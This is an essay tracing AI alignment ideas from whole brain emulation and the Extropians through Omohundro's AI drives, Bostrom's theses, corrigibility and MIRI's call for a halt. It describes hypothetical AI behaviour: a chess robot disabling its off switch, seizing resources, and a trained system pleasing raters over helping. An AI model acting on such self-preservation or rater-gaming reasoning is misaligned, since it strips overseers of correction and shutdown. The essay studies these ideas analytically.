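If *a* is 40%, *r* is 10% and *a*′ is 20%, the total risk with emulation first is 28%, so emulation first is better. But the push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead. If that AI carries a 60% risk, the push does more harm than good when the chance of producing it is above 37.5%. And if *a* is only 10%, a 10% risk from emulations cancels the benefit even if they later make AI perfectly safe. The case for emulation is therefore strongest for people who are very pessimistic about AI.

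Steps 1 and 2 are disputed. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from a foundation that promotes emulation, reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene doubted that the research would help AI developers much because, as Hanson had suggested, it could concentrate on measuring and copying a brain instead of working out how it thinks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Bostrom's side on partial emulations. But it also allows that another group might discover the dangerous methods first, in which case an emulation project would reveal little new. AI has already advanced a long way without detailed models of the brain, which weakens this part of Bostrom's argument and makes it less likely that emulation will come first.

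Step 4 is harder to avoid. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon accepted that emulation was not a stable end state but thought it might help people build safe AI. A hundred copies of a safety researcher, each running ten times as fast as a human, would do a thousand years of research in one year. But rivals could copy researchers who want to build AI quickly, so the advantage depends on who has the first emulations and how long they keep them to themselves.

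### How far emulation had come by 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have made the most progress in mapping. They have completed several wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. They have also imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish and traced the cells by computer, and are now checking the results. In 1989 Merkle could not say whether software that could trace neurons was a few years or a few centuries away. AI now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes, and correcting them is slow and expensive for large mammalian neurons.

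Recording a living brain is harder. Using dyes or proteins that glow when a cell is active, researchers can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse and nearly all the neurons in a larval zebrafish. But these methods blur individual signals together. No method has captured every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

A single graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and large clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain. These networks use simplified neurons and do not copy any particular person's brain. Scientists still cannot work out from a wiring diagram alone how strong each connection is or how each cell responds. Most models also leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons and affect mood and motivation. Hanson had warned that an upload with faulty emotional regulation would probably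 go mad. A copy without emotional regulation could also hardly be trusted to have the original's values.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, divides the remaining work into two tasks, each useless without the other: scanning a particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. The essay describes a human scan as feasible but likely to remain a large physical undertaking. A reader who agreed with the essay called emulation "a bad investment of time or money" for anyone worried about AI.

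In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that uploading would arrive in 2040 if no other breakthrough came first. Sandberg (2014) modelled the uncertainties in computing, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is possible at all. The cost of mapping a brain suggests how hard it would be to meet the 2040 date. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than zebrafish neurons.

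Researchers would have to cut the cost of mapping to just over one cent per neuron to map a human brain for a billion dollars, about what Merkle had hoped. The cost per neuron has halved about every five years since 1986. It would have to halve about once a year to reach one cent by 2040, and researchers would still need to learn how to turn the map into a working mind. AI might speed up this work enough to make 2040 possible. But an AI able to do most of that research would probably be powerful enough to be dangerous, so the emulation would come too late to serve as a safer first step.

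## From Friendly AI to AI alignment: what was kept, dropped and reversed

If emulation comes too late to help, the first superhuman mind will be a program whose goals depend on the people who build it. Yudkowsky began working on how to give such a program good goals in 2000, under the name Friendly AI, and many more researchers now work on the same problem as AI alignment. Alignment researchers kept his claims that greater intelligence does not bring better goals, and that people must get the goals right before a system becomes too capable to correct. They dropped his plan to design a mind by hand, and Yudkowsky now wants AI development stopped.

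### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) explained why a capable AI might resist correction and argued that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm. By "drives" he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which Goertzel helped to edit.

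*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a March 2008 presentation, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would try to stop people from turning it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. It would not need to feel fear or anger to do this. Suppose it expects to play 10,000 more games if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. It can then expect 9,000 games on average. If disabling the switch takes the time of 50 games, doing so raises the expected number to 9,950, so the robot disables it.

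An AI that rewrites itself has to be careful with its goals, because a small mistake could affect everything it does afterwards. Omohundro expected such an AI to state its goals explicitly as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can exploit this. Omohundro also expected the AI to guard its goals against changes, as Yudkowsky's car-painting AI would.

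Shulman suggested the most interesting exception. An AI might give itself a real desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and let others see this desire so that they leave it alone. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an AI would gain nothing by turning retaliation into an instinct, but his argument was about how fast the instinct would act. He did not consider that seeing it might deter others.

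Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent an AI from improving itself. If they made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the work. He wanted people to accept self-improvement and design its goals carefully. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that people at his early lectures had stood up and screamed at this argument.

### Bostrom's two theses

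In 2012 Bostrom stated the case more cautiously. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis can be true even if there are objective moral facts. A machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty recognises those facts. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning the rest of his week.

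The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher noted how much depends on the words "could be". When Bostrom answered objections, he relied on the assumption that a superintelligence could have stable, overwhelming final goals.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep checking that it has counted correctly. If it starts with a 1% chance of error and each check halves that chance, ten checks reduce it to about one in 100,000.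 Another check always helps a little, so the AI will continue unless checking has some downside for it.

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people achieve most of their goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. His claims were also weaker than Omohundro's. An agent that refuses all bets loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and one with good advisers may not need to be intelligent. He also gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which needs less intelligence once it has attached itself permanently to a rock, and digests part of its own brain.

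In the same paper Bostrom described three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will do. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, which is what Friendly AI required. It may have inherited its motives from a human brain, which is what supporters of uploading hoped for. Even if people don't know its goals or motives, they can still expect it to pursue the convergent means. This third ground gives them a reason to worry but doesn't show them how to make the AI safe.

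### How much den Otter and Minsky had seen

Much of the convergence argument was already on the Extropians list in March 2000. Den Otter called survival a "super-subgoal" that gives a mind reason to control its surroundings, and Omohundro's robot protects itself and takes resources for the same reasons. Minsky's example of an AI that might wipe out humanity to finish a mathematical proof had also shown how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster.

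Den Otter was less clear about final goals. He called survival and fun "logical" goals and compared a wish to protect humans to having a favourite colour, though he added that all these choices were ultimately arbitrary. He also expected a superintelligence's goals to drift, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom expected it to preserve them. Their view helps Yudkowsky's side of the old debate, because a mind that protects its goals is more likely to keep good ones, although bad ones also become more dangerous.

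Yudkowsky answered den Otter at length in 2000 and wrote about "convergent subgoals" the following year. Den Otter may have influenced him, but the only evidence is the timing and the similarity of the ideas.

### When would an AI leave people alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into mathematics. They divided the universe into *n* regions. An AI can act in each region, and its actions may use or produce resources. The value it places on the final outcome is a sum over the regions, where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*:

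*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Suppose people live in region 1 and the AI does not care what happens there, so *U*₁ is the same for every state. The AI can still gain from using the region. If it has 10 spare units of energy, it can use them to cover region 1 with solar panels that eventually produce 15, gaining 5 units without disrupting its plans elsewhere. If it has any use for the extra energy, it will build the panels unless its goals give it a reason not to.

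Some critics had argued that intelligent machines would become ethical because cooperation would benefit them. In this model the AI does trade with people, but only while it gains more from trade than from force. If trade yields 100 units and seizing everything yields 1,000 before losses from fighting, the AI trades only if it would lose more than 900 in the fight. Max More had expected powerful minds to benefit from cooperation, but had also wanted people to meet them from a position of strength. In this model, people would need that strength to make cooperation worthwhile for the AI.

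Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems were not difficult and would seem trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. The theorems apply to a perfect planner with fixed goals. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that humans do not obviously choose their actions to maximise a utility function, so a system can be generally intelligent without working this way.

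### The new names

When the institute gave up its Summit, it also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. According to MIRI (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The person who posted the news on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, thought the word "Singularity" had mostly lost its meaning.

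"Friendly AI" lasted almost two years longer. According to a contributor to *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?*, MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The contributor remembered the AI researcher Stuart Russell suggesting the word to MIRI that year, but Russell told another contributor that he had not coined the name. Arbital's encyclopedia article *AI alignment* credits him with the longer phrase "value alignment problem". MIRI left out "value" so that people would not think learning human values was the whole problem. The term spread slowly at first, and *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety?"* dates its real success to 2018, when a newsletter and then the Alignment Forum adopted it.

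The term "alignment" also put less emphasis on benefiting humanity, which Yudkowsky had made the defining feature of a Friendly AI. Arbital compares alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction, which leaves open who chooses the direction. Burden et al. call an AI aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with him but not Friendly. One reader of *Alignment and Safety, part one* still preferred the old term, arguing that ants need a superior intelligence to be friendly to them but have no reason to care whether it shares their goals.

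### From written goals to trained behaviour

Friendly AI was a plan for programmers to design an AI's goal system themselves. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI looked for the mathematics such a design would need, although Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that he distrusted mathematics. In 2000 he had also decided against giving programmers an override for the Sysop, but as part of this work MIRI's researchers wanted AIs to be "corrigible", meaning that they cooperate when people correct them or shut them down.

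The chess robot shows why this is difficult. Suppose it values an ordinary future at 10,000 games. If programmers make shutdown worth 9,000 games to it, it will resist being shut down, and if they make shutdown worth 11,000, it will misbehave until somebody presses the switch. They could try to make it indifferent to shutdown, but Burden et al. describe a result by Soares and colleagues in which an indifferent system has a reason to take large risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever the outcome is not among the best and so make up for its losses.

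Meanwhile, other researchers were building capable AI without designing its goals. From 2012, faster hardware let them train much larger neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers. To train a language model, developers start with random numbers and a large collection of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a training program changes the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After many repetitions, developers usually train the network further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or solutions that pass a test. They choose what to reward, but they do not write a goal into the network.

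Much of *Creating Friendly AI* does not apply to a trained neural network. Yudkowsky's car-painting AI could treat its goal as a hypothesis because programmers had given it an explicit goal and a degree of confidence in that goal. Nobody can reliably find a trained network's goal in its weights, so its developers have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned.

A system's behaviour can mislead the people training it. Suppose human raters judge answers correctly 98% of the time. In those cases, a system that tries to help people will behave like one that tries to please the raters. In the other 2%, training favours the second. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard's smiling-faces proposal, and it now applies to the main method of building AI.

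Training also has advantages for safety. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written, so programmers no longer have to teach this knowledge piece by piece. A system can understand human values without sharing them, but its developers can at least refer to those values when they train it. Researchers can also run experiments on working systems, as Goertzel had wanted, and Burden et al. describe a large increase in such work after 2014. Bostrom had thought that an AI that cared only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare, but with a trained network, developers cannot be sure they have instilled either goal.

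### The institute asks for a halt

MIRI no longer expects researchers to solve the alignment problem in time. It says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that it turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic about their own research and everyone else's. After the success of ChatGPT in 2023, they thought governments might be willing to act and began to seek an international halt. In *Research*, MIRI calls alignment "a fairly small part" of its present activities.

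In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published for a general audience in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. In their account, developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it, so its preferences may match what they want only under training conditions. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweet foods, which were rich in energy, but now also satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with preferences distorted in this way would want resources that people need and would have no reason to keep people alive.

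The book's certainty is its least convincing part. Training can produce the wrong preferences, but this does not show that it always will or that every error would be fatal. In May 2026 MIRI used milder wording, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track the chips they need. MIRI (2025) planned to keep working out how to enforce a halt, from the general plan to the details.

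When Yudkowsky demanded a realistic scenario from him in 2002, Leitl suggested tracking both hardware and published research. The treaty is much closer to a realistic scenario than anything Leitl offered. It would also have governments prevent anyone from doing something that could kill everybody else, which was one of the tasks Yudkowsky had once intended for the Sysop.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued that people could not avoid the danger from AI, and that "the sooner we confront it" the less chance something else had of killing them first. He could reverse this advice without changing his way of reasoning, as some invented figures show. Suppose an AI built now has a 5% chance of turning out well, and 50 years of preparation would raise this to 80%. If other dangers have a 10% chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity has only a 0.5% chance of lasting the 50 years. Waiting then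 gives a 0.4% chance of a good outcome, and hurrying gives 5%. If the other dangers have only a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting that long, and waiting gives about a 48% chance of a good outcome.

The feared war that had justified hurrying did not happen, and Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about AI. The old objection that cheaper computers would eventually make a ban unenforceable still applies, so what people do during the halt matters a great deal.

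### Smarter people first

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports in a footnote that MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, believe humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather make people more intelligent first, for example by uploading, and have those people work on alignment.

MIRI's proposed halt is close to a position Yudkowsky opposed in 1999, when den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he himself could transcend. But den Otter wanted to protect himself from every other Power, whereas MIRI wants smarter people to solve a problem for everyone. Yudkowsky also argued in 1999 that uploading would take too long, and the halt is meant to provide that time.

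Readers of the update debated whether this could work. One thought uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away. Another feared that even the nicest person, uploaded and made superintelligent, might destroy humanity by accident over millions of subjective years. Someone replied that a more capable mind should also make fewer mistakes, and that people could upload many different minds and enhance them slowly. That would limit the power of any one upload but also require the uploads to cooperate, as den Otter's group would have had to.

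### An Extropian reunion

In January 2026 Yudkowsky held an online debate with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) summarises the debate, and its writer places himself firmly in the pro-AI camp. More argued, as he had in 2000, that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help. Yudkowsky called Friendly AI a failed project because developers cannot see how today's systems work. He said he would be willing to have the United States and China bomb data centres in countries that broke a treaty, even if that led to a conventional war.

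More's position had also changed in one respect. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts current language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. If More is right, a halt would cause fewer deaths than his argument suggests, but it would also prevent less danger.

Other speakers preferred several imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 cases. But if one weakness defeats all of them in 2% of cases, the risk is at least 2%, however many similar safeguards people add. A superintelligence might search for such a weakness, so the disagreement is partly about whether its developers can make the safeguards different enough not to share one.

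The participants also discussed merging with AI or using it to enhance human minds, and Yudkowsky was sceptical. His institute supports enhancement during a halt, when people would not have to keep pace with machines that were still improving. "We're not aligned," Vita-More said of the speakers, who had known each other for decades. The Mindplex writer took this as a reason to live with some misalignment in AI too. People can live with misalignment among themselves partly because no one is powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

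### "Someone worse will build it first"

In 2002 Lee Corbin argued to Leitl that somebody would build superhuman AI anyway. That argument later became a reason to found companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic has defended its work similarly, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

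A careful company can improve the odds of a good outcome by winning the race, but it can also make the race faster. Suppose a careless company working alone would produce a good outcome 20% of the time. A careful rival then enters, with a 40% chance of finishing first. If both hurry, a win by the careful company might turn out well 30% of the time, and a win by the careless one 10%. The chance of a good outcome falls to 18%. The careful company's entry might have helped if neither had hurried.

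An agreement to slow down would reduce that pressure. In September 2026, some of the companies' leaders called for a slower pace, which is much less than the halt MIRI wants.

### Does it matter where the ideas came from?

Some critics use this history as evidence against the whole field. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of general AI to related movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism, and connect these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use talk of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid responsibility for present harms, such as worker exploitation and concentrated power. The science journalist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), treats superintelligence, uploading and space colonies as parts of one ideology of technological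 salvation that suits the billionaires who fund it.

The critics are right about much of AI alignment's origins. Yudkowsky developed his ideas among the Extropians, and Bostrom's 2012 paper quotes him and cites Shulman and the Extropian Alexander Chislenko. The Singularity Institute also influenced AI companies. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), two founders of DeepMind went to the 2010 Singularity Summit to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who then funded them. But a resemblance, such as the one between Leitl's measures and MIRI's treaty, does not show that one led to the other.

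The usual reply is that the origin of an idea, such as Omohundro's argument about the off switch, does not settle whether it is true. Turing and Good also worried about controlling superior machines decades before the Extropians. Transhumanists themselves disagree about AI. More and Yudkowsky belonged to the same movement and now disagree about whether to build it.

The origins of the worry about AI still matter when people cite the number of experts who share it. If a hundred researchers were convinced by the same few authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. These origins may also explain why the early writers wrote far more about who might control a superintelligence than about who would do the work of building it or bear the burdens along the way.

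Gebru and Torres also have a technical objection that does not depend on ancestry. Engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but not one that is supposed to do everything in every situation where people might use it. They therefore want developers to stop pursuing general AI and build systems with defined purposes instead. MIRI wants to stop many of the same projects, although Gebru and Torres regard its warnings of extinction as a distraction from the harm AI companies are already doing.
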